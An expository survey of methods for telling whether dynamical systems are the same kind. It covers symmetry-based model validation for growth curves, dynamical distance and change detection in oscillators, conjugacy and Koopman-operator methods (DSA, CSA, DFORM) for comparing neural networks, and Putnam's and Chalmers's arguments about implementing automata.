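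## Growth curves, ecosystems and oscillators: validating a model and detecting change

A model can reproduce a growth curve exactly and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes the population. Suppose a colony of 20 bacteria follows the logistic equation with a limit of 100, and reaches 42.9 after one hour and 69.2 after two. Another model matches this curve by adding a preset number of bacteria each hour, regardless of the colony's size: 22.9 in the first hour, 26.4 in the second, and so on. Both models fit the curve, but if the colony starts with 40 bacteria instead, the logistic equation predicts that it will still level off at 100, while the other model predicts 120.

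A model may describe the data we have, predict further data of the same kind, or predict the effects of interventions. Most statistical checks cover only the first two. For example, *Modeling of the Bacterial Growth Curve* (Zwietering, Jongenburger and colleagues, 1990) compared five S-shaped functions by how well they fit measurements. This comparison doesn't test whether a function correctly predicts how the curve changes when the starting population changes. Jantzen addresses this problem in *Dynamical Symmetries and Model Validation*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Complexity in Mathematics, Epistemology, and Science*, edited by Fillion, Corless and Kotsireas (2019).

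Engineers sometimes also check a model's "structural validity", which in the strict sense means that the model works in the same way as its target, component by component. Jantzen thinks this requirement is too strict. To control a system, we need a model that correctly predicts how the system's behaviour changes under intervention, even if the model works by a different mechanism.

Ecologists particularly need tests that a wrong model can fail. Song and Levine write in *Rigorous validation of ecological models against empirical time series* that the difficulty of ruling models out has led to "an accumulation of models but not an accumulation of confidence".

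### Comparing a model's symmetries with its target's

Jantzen's method compares a target with a model in the same way that it compares two species of bacteria. The 2016 algorithm tests whether a symmetry measured in the target differs from the model's corresponding symmetry.

Consider two rival growth laws, both of the form

$$
\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right)
$$

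With $\beta = 1$ this is the logistic equation, whose symmetries multiply $x/(K-x)$ by a constant. With $\beta = 2$, the quantity that grows exponentially is $x^2/(K^2 - x^2)$, so the symmetries multiply that by a constant instead. Suppose $K = 100$ and two cultures start at 20 and 33.3. When the first culture reaches 42.9, the second should be at 60 if $\beta = 1$ and at 63.5 if $\beta = 2$.

Jantzen first tried the method on a simulated population that followed neither law. Its growth rate was $rx(1 - (x/K)^{3/2})^2$, and the measurements included random error. Jantzen fitted each model to a curve starting from 5, then used the fitted constants to predict a curve starting from 15.

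| Model | Total squared error, fitted curve | Total squared error, new curve | Symmetry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic ($\beta = 1$) | 22.1 | 95.9 | Rejected |
| $\beta = 2$ | 128 | 310 | Rejected |

The symmetry test rejected both models, even though the logistic equation predicted the new curve well enough that someone looking only at the errors could reasonably conclude it was close to the truth. This result applied only to the models with their fitted constants, so Jantzen then searched for the logistic symmetry that best matched the data, whatever the constants. The test rejected that one too, which counts against the logistic equation itself.

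### A colony on a microtiter plate

Jantzen also used measurements of real bacteria from an experiment on three strains in three environments. Jantzen chose, from many colonies, the one whose growth curve looked most like those of the two models, to make the models as hard as possible to reject. The two models fitted it almost equally well, with a slight advantage for $\beta = 2$. The symmetry test strongly rejected both.

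This is weaker evidence for the method than the simulation is. The models' errors followed an obvious pattern, so ordinary checks of a single curve would probably have rejected both models too, as Jantzen acknowledges. Jantzen also compared only the best-fitting version of each model, and nobody intervened on the colony to see whether the models' predictions would fail.

The experiment recorded only one growth curve for this colony, so Jantzen cut it in two, as in the experiment with sand and topsoil. Splitting a curve lets researchers use existing observations, but if the bacteria were still adapting to their medium, the test could reject a model that was right about the effect of size. The test assumes that no hidden variables drive the system, which Jantzen lists as an important limitation. Song and Levine avoid this assumption by testing relationships that a model implies between observable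 quantities, whatever the unobserved factors are.

Spector (2023), in *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models*, also used symmetries to choose between growth models. Spector used the symmetries of the models' differential equations and applied them to simulated data and to coral measurements from the Great Barrier Reef.

### Symmetries of random systems

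Pairing two growth curves doesn't work if growth is random. Suppose that each hour a colony either stays the same size or grows by half, with equal probability. Doubling the colony should be a symmetry, because a colony of 10 becomes 10 or 15, and a colony of 20 becomes 20 or 30. But in a single experiment the first colony might grow to 15 while the second stays at 20, which is not double 15.

The definition of a symmetry for random systems therefore concerns probability distributions. Let $\gamma$ be the distribution of a system's state and $\Lambda_t(\gamma)$ the distribution after time $t$. A change $\sigma$ to the distribution is a dynamical symmetry if

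$$
\Lambda_t(\sigma(\gamma)) = \sigma(\Lambda_t(\gamma))
$$

for every starting distribution $\gamma$ and every $t$. In the example, doubling first and waiting an hour gives a half chance each of 20 and 30, and so does waiting first.

In the 2019 chapter, Jantzen estimated such a symmetry from averages. Ten simulated populations started from 5 and ten from 15, and Jantzen paired the two groups' averages at each time. The test rejected the logistic model when the populations followed a random version of the $\beta = 2$ law, and accepted it when they followed a random logistic law.

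Jantzen assumes here that the average of many random logistic populations follows the ordinary logistic curve, which is only approximately true. With $r = 1$ and $K = 100$, colonies of 40 and 60 both grow at a rate of 24 per hour, but a colony of 50, their average, grows at 25. With enough randomness, this discrepancy could make the test reject a correct model.

### A distance between systems

Shea-Blymyer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions. Their method also measures how much two systems differ, which the earlier test did not.

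They run each system many times from one starting state or distribution (the "untransformed" runs) and many times from another (the "transformed" runs). They then pair states from the two groups at the same time. If $\gamma_i$ and $\tilde\gamma_i$ are the distributions of the two groups at the $i$th of $n$ times, the distribution of the pairs is

$$
\gamma^*(x, \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i(x)\,\tilde\gamma_i(\tilde{x})
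$$

For a system without randomness, these are just the pairs of measurements that Jantzen used for bacteria.

The dynamical distance between systems A and B is the energy distance between their distributions of pairs. Its standard formula is

$$
D^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert P_A - P_B\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert P_A - P_A'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert P_B - P_B'\rVert
$$

where $P_A$ and $P_A'$ are independent random pairs from system A, $P_B$ and $P_B'$ are independent random pairs from system B, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. It measures how much further apart pairs from different systems are than pairs from the same system. The published article has a plus sign before the second term, which must be a misprint, because it would put a system at a positive distance from itself. Shea-Blymyer (2019), in *Distinguishing Dynamical Kinds*, explains that the group first tried another measure, the Hellinger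 distance, but it was too slow because it required estimating a probability density for each system.

### Matching the time scales

Two systems can share a symmetry and still produce different pairs, because one moves through its states faster. Take the two logistic species with a limit of 100 from the previous case, one of which triples $x/(K-x)$ every hour while the other multiplies it by nine. If we start cultures of each at 1 and 25 and measure them every hour, the pairs are:

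| Hour | Slow species | Fast species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 25 | 1, 25 |
| 1 | 2.9, 50 | 8.3, 75 |
| 2 | 8.3, 75 | 45.0, 96.4 |
| 3 | 21.4, 90 | 88.0, 99.6 |
| 4 | 45.0, 96.4 | 98.5, 100.0 |

All of these pairs lie on the same curve, but the energy distance between the two columns is about 4.9. Dropping the last two measurements of the fast species reduces this distance to about 1.5. If we also measured the fast species every half hour, the two sets of pairs would be identical and the distance would be 0.

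Shea-Blymyer and colleagues automate the first of these steps. Their program tries many places to cut off one system's runs and chooses the one that makes its untransformed runs most similar to the other system's. It then swaps the systems, repeats the search, and keeps whichever cut gives the smaller dynamical distance. If the untransformed runs then have the same distribution at matching times, the distance depends only on the symmetries. Otherwise, part of it reflects the remaining mismatch.

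The researchers write that the distance is 0 if and only if two systems belong to the same dynamical kind. This claim is too strong for the experiments they describe, because two starting states reveal only one of the symmetries that the systems would have to share.

### When nobody can set the starting state

Ecologists often have one long recording of a system they can't restart. Shea-Blymyer and colleagues cut such a recording into short pieces and treat each piece as a separate run. They find the direction in which the pieces' starting states vary most and pick one point on each side of the average along that direction. They use the pieces that start nearest to one point as the untransformed runs and those that start nearest to the other as the transformed runs. This assumes that the system's law stays the same throughout the recording. The researchers also have to choose how far apart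 the two groups should be and how widely each should spread, and they don't yet know how to do this efficiently.

When a system has hidden variables and researchers can set the starting values of the observed ones, they must also assume that doing so always produces the same distribution of the hidden variables. They can check this by repeating the experiment and seeing whether the later results have a stable distribution.

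If researchers can neither set the starting state nor observe every variable, they must assume that all the variables stay within limits, that the system keeps returning close to its earlier states, and that each observed state corresponds to a fixed distribution of hidden states. A swinging pendulum meets these conditions. We can't predict its direction from its position alone, but over a long recording it moves left from any given point half the time and right the other half. A growing colony fails the second condition because it never returns to its earlier sizes.

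Other work uses symmetry to learn more from a single recording. *Adaptive Symmetry Discovery for Dynamical System Identification* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) studies how to estimate a system's parameters from one recording when the system has an unknown symmetry.

### Competing species

Shea-Blymyer and colleagues tested the distance on simulations of two competing species, using the Lotka–Volterra equations that Jantzen used in 2016. In the reference system, the growth rates were 1 and 2, and both carrying capacities were 100. Runs started with either 5 or 8 of each species. When they multiplied both growth rates by up to 5, the distance from the reference system stayed near 0, as it should for systems of the same kind. When they multiplied the carrying capacities instead, the distance rose and then levelled off. Adding measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 didn't change this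 pattern.

The second result is less informative than it looks. Multiplying both carrying capacities by the same number is equivalent to counting the animals in a different unit, so the distance detects a difference that a change of units would remove. Larger carrying capacities also lead to larger populations, which much simpler measures would detect.

The researchers repeated the test with random growth, using ten runs from each starting state. The results followed the same pattern, even when the program received only the average of the two populations. However, doubling the growth rates of a random system is strictly equivalent to speeding it up only if its noise intensity also rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The researchers kept the intensity fixed, so the systems they counted as the same kind may not have shared every symmetry.

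Shea-Blymyer and colleagues then varied the noise intensity from 0 to 9. Without noise, doubling the carrying capacities gave a distance of about 4, and doubling the growth rates gave a distance near 0. This difference shrank as the noise increased, and all the distances were close to 0 at intensities of 6 and above. They expected this because they thought very strong noise would make every system behave like the same random process.

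The equations suggest a more specific explanation. With growth rate $r$ and noise intensity $s$, the logarithm of a small population changes on average by $r - s^2/2$ per unit of time. The highest growth rate in the experiment was 4, so at a noise intensity of 6 the average change is at most −14, and every population quickly dies out. Extinct populations look alike whatever laws they followed, so a small distance between very noisy systems is poor evidence that they share a law.

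The distance also responds to other differences, such as how strongly the species interact and whether the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow rapidly. In one test with four species, the researchers gradually changed the parameters so that the system passed through a narrow chaotic region. Its distance from a non-chaotic reference rose there, while a direct comparison of the population curves changed steadily and did not show the transition. But researchers can't tell from a large distance which kind of difference caused it, unless they already know enough about the systems to rule out the others.

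### Oscillators that look alike

A test with three sets of oscillators gives better evidence that the distance tracks causes and not appearances, because all the recordings vary over the same range. Each set contains three oscillators, and each oscillator has an angle $\theta_i$ that advances at its own natural frequency $\omega_i$ while the others pull on it:

$$
\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{\kappa}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)
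$$

The coupling $\kappa$ determines how strongly the oscillators pull on each other. It is 1 in systems A and C, and 0 in system B, where no oscillator affects any other. The natural frequencies in C are twice those in A. Shea-Blymyer and colleagues compared one recording of each system in three ways. The last column uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two recordings in time to match their shapes as closely as possible.

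| Systems | Dynamical distance | Difference in averages | Time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.38 | 0.014 | 294 |
| A and C | 0.575 | 0.032 | 425 |
| B and C | 3.36 | 0.028 | 426 |

A is most similar to B when the systems are compared by their averages or by time warping, and the recordings of A and B look alike. But A is much closer to C, the other system with coupled oscillators, by the dynamical distance. A and C have the same causal graph but are not exactly the same dynamical kind. Doubling the frequencies without also doubling the coupling changes more than the system's speed.

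### Detecting when oscillators uncouple

The same distance can show when a system's causes change, by comparing earlier and later parts of one recording. Shea-Blymyer and colleagues simulated three coupled oscillators for 200 time units. The coupling was 1 until time 95, fell steadily to 0 by time 105, and stayed there. At each moment, they calculated the distance between the 10 time units before it and the 10 after it, with a small gap between them. They treated the first 30 time units as normal and set an alarm threshold from the variation in the distance during that period.

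The distance crossed the threshold very close to time 95, when the coupling began to fall. For comparison, the researchers used the matrix profile, a standard method for finding stretches of a recording unlike any other. It gave a false alarm around time 40, when the coupling hadn't changed. An unusual stretch may only mean that the system has reached states it hadn't visited before.

The researchers then discarded half of the data, keeping only the cosine of each oscillator's angle. To make up for the missing information, they lengthened the two periods the method compares from 10 time units to 15. The method again raised a single alarm at about time 95. These results come from simulations of one small system, and the method needs a period that researchers can safely assume is normal.

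Shea-Blymyer and colleagues suggest using the method to look for changes in volcanoes and in ecosystems that may be about to collapse. The method needs data from after the change, which could be a serious drawback for these uses. With 10 time units of data on each side, the program can't calculate the distance at time 95 until about time 105, when the oscillators have already uncoupled completely.

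## Logistic growth and logistic maps: sameness up to a relabelling of states

Two colonies with limits of 100 and 90 belong to different dynamical kinds, even if they differ only because someone measured them in different units. Conjugacy avoids this problem by letting us relabel one system's states before we compare it with the other. Suppose $f$ takes each state of one system to its next state, and $g$ does the same for the other. The systems are conjugate if

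$$
h(f(x)) = g(h(x))
$$

for every state $x$, where the relabelling $h$ is continuous and reversible, with a continuous inverse. Mathematicians write this as $h \circ f = g \circ h$. If time is continuous, the equation must hold for every length of time. It compares only how whole states follow one another, not the parts that produce them, which becomes a problem for logic circuits.

Suppose $x/(K-x)$ triples every hour in both colonies. Then $h(x) = 0.9x$ turns the first colony's growth exactly into the second's:

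$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
20 & \xrightarrow{\ \times 0.9\ } & 18\\
{\scriptstyle \text{one hour}}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle \text{one hour}}\\
42.9 & \xrightarrow{\ \times 0.9\ } & 38.6
\end{array}
$$

The two bank accounts from the first section are also conjugate, because relabelling each balance x in the account with deposits as x + 100 gives the plain account.

A continuous, reversible dynamical symmetry is a conjugacy from a system to itself. If $h$ is a conjugacy from one system to another, applying such a symmetry of the first system and then $h$ gives another conjugacy, so two systems with one relabelling between them usually have many.

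### Units and time scales

Two species with the same limit but different growth rates also belong to the same dynamical kind, as Jantzen showed. They are conjugate too, but the relabelling is less obvious, because an hour for one species has to correspond to an hour for the other. Suppose $u = x/(K-x)$ triples every hour in the slow species and grows ninefold in the fast one. Squaring $u$ converts slow states to the corresponding fast ones, since $(3u)^2 = 9u^2$. With a limit of 100, a slow colony of 20 corresponds to a fast colony of 5.9. An hour later they have grown to 42.9 and 36.0, which also correspond.

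In general, $h$ raises $u$ to the power $r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the growth rates. Near zero, $u$ is almost proportional to $x$, so $h$ behaves like a power of $x$. In the example, $h$ is flat at zero, and its inverse, which behaves like a square root, is infinitely steep there. We can't avoid this by choosing a different relabelling. Once we match one slow colony with one fast colony, following both through time fixes all the other matches, and the result is always a constant times $u^2$. The two systems are therefore conjugate but not smoothly conjugate, which would require both $h$ and its inverse to have a finite slope everywhere. The inverse has an infinite slope only at the empty dish and at the limit.

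Over a small enough range of states, a smooth relabelling is approximately a change of units, which doesn't affect percentage growth rates. Smooth conjugacy therefore preserves the rate at which a tiny colony grows and the rate at which a nearly full one approaches its limit. Both rates are $r$ for the logistic equation, but they are $r$ and $2r$ for the law with $\beta = 2$ from the previous case, so no choice of constants makes the two laws smoothly conjugate.

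| Systems | Same dynamical kind | Conjugate | Smoothly conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic growth, limits of 100 and 90, equal $r$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic growth, equal limits, different $r$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, equal limits | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential growth and exponential decay | Yes | No | No |

The last pair is not conjugate because growing colonies move away from the empty dish and shrinking ones move towards it.

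A change of units can alter a system's dynamical kind but not its smooth conjugacy class, and the reverse holds for a change of speed. Ordinary conjugacy depends on neither in these examples, and it puts any two growth laws that rise from zero and level off in the same class. To make "logistic growth" a single class, we can allow changes of units and of the clock's speed but no other relabelling. All logistic equations then match each other but not the law with $\beta = 2$.

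*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) describes how linear systems that behave very differently can still be equivalent if the relabelling only has to be continuous. Two linear systems with the same number of variables are equivalent in this sense if every state of both returns to rest. For small swings, a pendulum that swings many times before it stops is therefore equivalent to one that sinks slowly through honey. Conjugacy does preserve the length of a cycle, however, so any system conjugate to one with a 24-hour cycle must have a 24-hour cycle too.

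### Koopman operators

We can work out $h$ by hand for two growth laws, but for two brains or neural networks it could be any continuous function of hundreds of variables. One way to make $h$ easier to find is to follow measurements of the states instead of the states themselves.

The logistic map is a version of logistic growth that moves in steps, such as yearly generations:

$$
f_k(x) = kx(1-x)
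$$

Here $x$ is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one. With $k = 2$, a population of 0.2 goes to 0.32, then 0.44, and settles at 0.5. With $k = 4$, the same starting population goes to 0.64, 0.92, then 0.29, and the sequence is chaotic.

A measurement is any function $u$ that assigns a number to each state, such as $x$ or $x^2$. The Koopman operator turns each measurement into the reading that it will give one step later:

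$$
(\mathcal{K}u)(x) = u(f(x))
$$

For the logistic map, the next reading of $x$ is $kx - kx^2$, which is a weighted sum of the current readings of $x$ and $x^2$. The next reading of $x^2$ is $k^2x^2 - 2k^2x^3 + k^2x^4$. The map itself is curved, but the operator is linear, because the next reading of a sum of measurements is the sum of their next readings. The cost is that the list of measurements never ends, as predicting $x$ requires $x^2$, predicting $x^2$ requires $x^4$, and so on. In practice, researchers choose a finite list $\Phi(x)$ and fit a matrix $F$ that predicts the next readings as well as possible:

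$$
\Phi(f(x)) \approx F\,\Phi(x)
$$

A relabelling of states also translates measurements. If $\Psi$ is the list for the other system and $G$ is its matrix, the translation is a matrix $P$ with $\Psi(h(x)) = P\,\Phi(x)$. When the lists are complete enough for these equations to be exact, conjugacy implies

$$
PF = GP
$$

since translating and then predicting must give the same readings as predicting and then translating. We can check this with the bank accounts, using a list that contains only the constant 1 and the balance:

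$$
F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 10 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 100 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The second row of $F$ sets the next balance to 10 plus 1.1 times the current one, and the second row of $P$ adds 100 to the balance. Both $PF$ and $GP$ have the rows (1, 0) and (110, 1.1).

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

In 2023 Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, used Koopman operators to compare recurrent neural networks, whose activity at each step depends on their activity at the step before. Existing methods compared the shapes that the activity traces out, but networks can carry out the same computation with differently shaped activity. The new method, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), starts from recordings. For each system, the list of measurements consists of the current activity and the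 activity at a number of earlier steps. DSA reduces this list to the combinations that vary most and fits a matrix that predicts their next values. It then looks for the best match between the two systems' matrices, $A_x$ and $A_y$:

$$
d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C \in O(n)} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F
$$

$O(n)$ is the set of orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect but don't stretch. The bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Restricting the search to orthogonal matrices makes $d$ a proper distance, so that, for example, the distance between two systems is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Ostrow and colleagues remark that someone who only wants to identify conjugacy could search all invertible matrices instead.

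They tested DSA on 240 networks trained to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. All of the networks solve this task with eight stable states, one for each combination of pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. Comparing shapes sorted the networks by architecture, but DSA gave distances close to zero between them, and a classifier using these distances identified the architecture only slightly better than by guessing. They also tuned the inputs to three kinds of network so that their average activity looked the same, although one kind had two stable states, one had a continuous line of them and one had a single stable state. DSA distinguished the three kinds almost perfectly.

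### Orthogonal matches and conjugacy

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that an orthogonal match between Koopman operators is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

The bank accounts show why it isn't necessary. They are conjugate through the matrix $P$, but no orthogonal matrix relates them. Rotations and reflections leave the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged, and this sum is 102.21 for $F$ but 2.21 for $G$. DSA's formula therefore gives a distance of at least 8.6 between the two matrices.

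The correct translation is orthogonal only in special cases, such as when the relabelling preserves the weight of every set of states. If a set's weight is its length, a mirror reflection preserves it but $h(x) = 0.9x$ does not. DSA could partly avoid this problem by weighting states by how often a recording visits them, because matching recordings would then give matching weights. But the two systems' shortened lists of measurements may still not correspond.

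Godara and colleagues use systems called Bernoulli shifts to show that an orthogonal match isn't sufficient. In the first system, a reader moves one place at a time along a row of coin tosses that is endless in both directions. The state is the whole row as seen from the reader's position. In the second system, the row consists of rolls of a three-sided die.

We can measure the coins by scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails at some position, such as five places ahead. One step later, the same measurement gives the score that was six places ahead. Multiplying the scores at several positions gives further measurements, which shift in the same way. Each of these measurements belongs to an endless chain, and the Koopman operator moves it one link along. The die has chains of the same kind, and both systems have infinitely many of them, plus a constant measurement. We can therefore pair off the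 chains, which gives a perfect match of the orthogonal type, extended to infinitely many dimensions.

But the systems are not conjugate. A row stays the same after one step only if all its entries are equal. There are two such rows of coins and three of dice, so no relabelling can match them one to one. Godara and colleagues add to each system a label that never changes, which doubles both counts, but the same argument applies.

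Pairing off the chains isn't a relabelling because it ignores products. A relabelling $h$ must translate the product of two measurements into the product of their translations, and most orthogonal matrices don't do this. Searching all invertible matrices, as Ostrow and colleagues suggest, wouldn't solve this problem, because every orthogonal matrix is invertible. The example concerns exact, infinite operators, so it doesn't show how often DSA makes this mistake with real recordings.

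### Restricting the search to relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which considers only translations that come from a relabelling. The researcher supplies a family of candidates $h_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for one or more adjustable numbers. For each candidate, CSA fits the matrix $P_\theta$ that best translates the measurements, then checks how nearly it satisfies the conjugacy equation. The distance is the smallest error it finds:

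$$
d_{\text{CSA}} = \inf_\theta \frac{\lVert P_\theta F - G P_\theta \rVert_F}{\lVert P_\theta \rVert_F}
$$

They tested this on ten logistic maps, with $k$ equally spaced from 2 to 4. They calculated the distance between every pair of maps, then replaced one map in each pair with a copy relabelled by $h_\theta(x) = x + \theta\sin(\pi x)$ and calculated the distances again. With $\theta = 0.1$, a population of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Since each copy is conjugate to its original, the pattern of distances should stay the same. As $\theta$ rose from 0 to 0.3, the correlation between the old and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA, which also recovered $\theta$ accurately.

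When the researchers instead described the same maps with two lists of measurements, one of waves and the other of polynomials, the correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

Another test used measurements at successive time steps, as DSA normally does. Each system moved a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5 at each step, and the researchers relabelled its states with wavy functions. CSA's distance between a system and its relabelled twin never exceeded about 0.08. DSA's distance, adjusted for the size of the matrices, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger.

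These results show that DSA can treat conjugate systems as different, but they don't show that CSA would work on an unknown pair. In every test, the researchers gave CSA a family of relabellings that included the true one, and in the main test it only had to find $\theta$. The version for successive time steps also calculated measurements at new states from the systems' equations, which researchers recording from a brain don't have.

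The test on logistic maps also compared each method's distances with that method's earlier distances, rather than checking them against which maps are actually conjugate. Four of the ten maps, those with $k$ between 2 and 3, are conjugate to one another. In all four, the population alternately overshoots and undershoots a steady level before settling at it. But a smooth relabelling would have to preserve $k$, the factor by which a very small population grows, so no relabelling in CSA's smooth family connects them exactly. CSA's answer therefore depends on which relabellings the researcher includes, even for conjugate systems.

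### Learning the relabelling

Chen and colleagues train a neural network to find the relabelling, so they don't have to choose a narrow family of relabellings. Their method, DFORM, starts from the equations of two systems, which give every state an arrow showing the direction and speed of change. It adjusts the relabelling to make the first system's arrows point the same way as the second's. It ignores the arrows' lengths, so systems that follow the same paths at different speeds can still match. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the arrows, so 1 is a perfect match. DFORM calculates the score for mapping each system onto the other and takes the lower value.

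Ignoring speed solves the problem of the 24-hour cycle but means the method can't distinguish growth laws. If two populations rise towards the same limit, all their arrows point the same way, and the score is 1 without any relabelling. DFORM has an optional mode that takes speed into account.

Chen and colleagues tested DFORM on recurrent networks with up to 128 units. They relabelled each network with a random linear transformation and checked whether DFORM put its stable states in the right places. The match was nearly perfect for orthogonal transformations and generally above 0.9 for others. However, they kept the best of five attempts by this same measure. A researcher who didn't know the right places couldn't choose this way and might do worse.

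Some other attempts matched the networks well near the origin but put more distant stable states in the wrong places. Near the origin, a network behaves almost linearly, and the linear approximation has symmetries that the full network lacks. Combining the right relabelling with one of these symmetries gives a relabelling that still matches the approximations but not the full networks. Chen and colleagues argue that any method based on an inexact linear approximation has this weakness, including DSA, which doesn't produce a relabelling that researchers could check.

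Two systems can also score highly without matching well. Two Van der Pol oscillators, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, had cycles of clearly different shapes. A linear relabelling scored 0.904 even though it couldn't turn one cycle into the other, and a nonlinear one scored 0.971. Chen and colleagues also compared a simple cycle with 30 models of brain activity, each fitted to scans of one person at rest. Models with a stable cycle generally scored above about 0.8, but so did some models without one.

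### DSA as a practical measure

CSA and DFORM currently need either the systems' equations or a good guess at the relabelling. DSA needs only recordings, and its distances can be informative even if they don't measure conjugacy. For example, Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 21 statistics recorded during a network's training to identify which of four learning rules was used. A simple classifier based on DSA distances was right 88.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for a similar classifier in earlier work on the same data.

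DSA also distinguished a ring from a line in simulations of the neurons that track the direction of an animal's head. In this network, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons. When the researchers distorted the activity without breaking the ring, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. When they removed neurons to turn the ring into a line, the distance between the two was almost π/2. The distance began to rise slightly before the ring was complete, as they had expected with noisy data.

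In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests with fastDSA, which chooses the size of the matrices automatically and finds the orthogonal match more quickly. The results were similar to DSA's. For the distorted ring, the article says in one place that fastDSA is about 15 times faster and in another that it is at least 150 times faster. Either speedup would help when comparing hundreds of networks, but a faster search for an orthogonal match doesn't answer Godara and colleagues' objection.

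One of fastDSA's reported successes illustrates the problem. Behrad and colleagues simulated two systems that return to rest at the same two rates but along different directions. The fastDSA method separated them, while a method that compares only the rates did poorly. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns one system's equations into the other's, apart from some small nonlinear terms. The two systems are conjugate close to the resting state, where the simulations began, so a test of conjugacy should have matched them there.

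DSA also has difficulty with outside influences, because it assumes that a system's own state determines what it does next. In *InputDSA*, Huang and Rajan (2026) extend DSA to estimate the effect of inputs separately. They applied it to artificial flies trained to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind. The five best flies differed from the five worst in how wind and odour affected their networks, but not significantly in the networks' internal dynamics. InputDSA also relies on an orthogonal match.

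A DSA distance is easiest to interpret when compared with distances calculated with the same settings for systems whose relationship is already known. If two unknown networks are as close as two copies of a ring attractor, and much closer than a ring attractor and a line attractor, that is some evidence that they work alike. But researchers can't tell from the distance alone whether the networks are conjugate.

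## Logic circuits: the same state transitions from different parts

Because conjugacy lets us relabel whole states, systems with very different parts can have the same table of transitions. Philosophers met this problem when asking what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in a system rather than by what the system is made of, so a human and an octopus could share a state such as pain. Hilary Putnam, who had proposed an early version of this view, argued in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that some of these roles are far too easy to fill.

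A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object that interacts with its surroundings implements every finite automaton that has no inputs.

### Putnam's rock

Take a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Now consider a rock on a windowsill. Light and gravity from its surroundings constantly affect it, so Putnam argues that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let $p_1$ stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, $p_2$ for those in the second, and so on. We can then label them with the states of the traffic light:

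| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $p_5$ | $p_6$ |
| Label | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

"Green" here means "$p_1$ or $p_4$", and an amber state follows every green state. The rock's states during the same six minutes could be mapped to any other automaton without inputs, because the construction uses only the fact that the rock's states never repeat.

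Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the labels only describe what happened, while an implementation also has to get right what would have happened in other circumstances. He doesn't object that "$p_1$ or $p_4$" is an unnatural state, because there seems to be no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, if a cloud had passed in the second minute, the rock might have gone from $p_1$ to a state with no label, so its green state doesn't reliably lead to its amber state. Second, suppose the traffic light also has a flashing amber state, which is always followed by red. The light never entered that state during the six minutes, so nothing about the rock corresponds to it.

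Chalmers then shows that both faults are easy to repair by adding a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock ticks reliably in all conditions, and the dial stays where someone puts it. When the dial is at 1, we label the ticks green, amber, red and so on. When it is at 2, we label them flashing amber, red, green and so on. If the clock never runs out of new states, every transition holds reliably, including the ones that didn't occur. Anything with such a clock and dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

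Specifying inputs and outputs restricts what counts as an implementation less than one might expect. Putnam argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. This fails if the object would have responded wrongly to inputs it didn't receive, but adding a complete record of past inputs to the object again repairs the argument. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it also implements the prime tester by this definition.

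### Dividing the system into parts

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, one for each part, and each part has a rule that determines its next value from the current values and any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if we can assign a separate physical region to each part, and label the states of each region, so that every possible combination of values reliably leads to the next combination the rules specify.

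Suppose that at each step, lamp X copies lamp Y, and Y does the opposite of X. If we write 1 for on and 0 for off, with X's value first, the lamps go from 00 to 01 to 11 to 10 and back to 00. The hand of a four-position clock also cycles through four states, and we could label them 00, 01, 11 and 10. But "X is on" would then mean "the hand is at 3 or 4", and "Y is on" would mean "the hand is at 2 or 3". Both are facts about the same hand, so the clock fails the requirement that X and Y be in separate regions. Chalmers shows that without some such requirement, anything that implements the simple automaton would also implement the combinatorial one.

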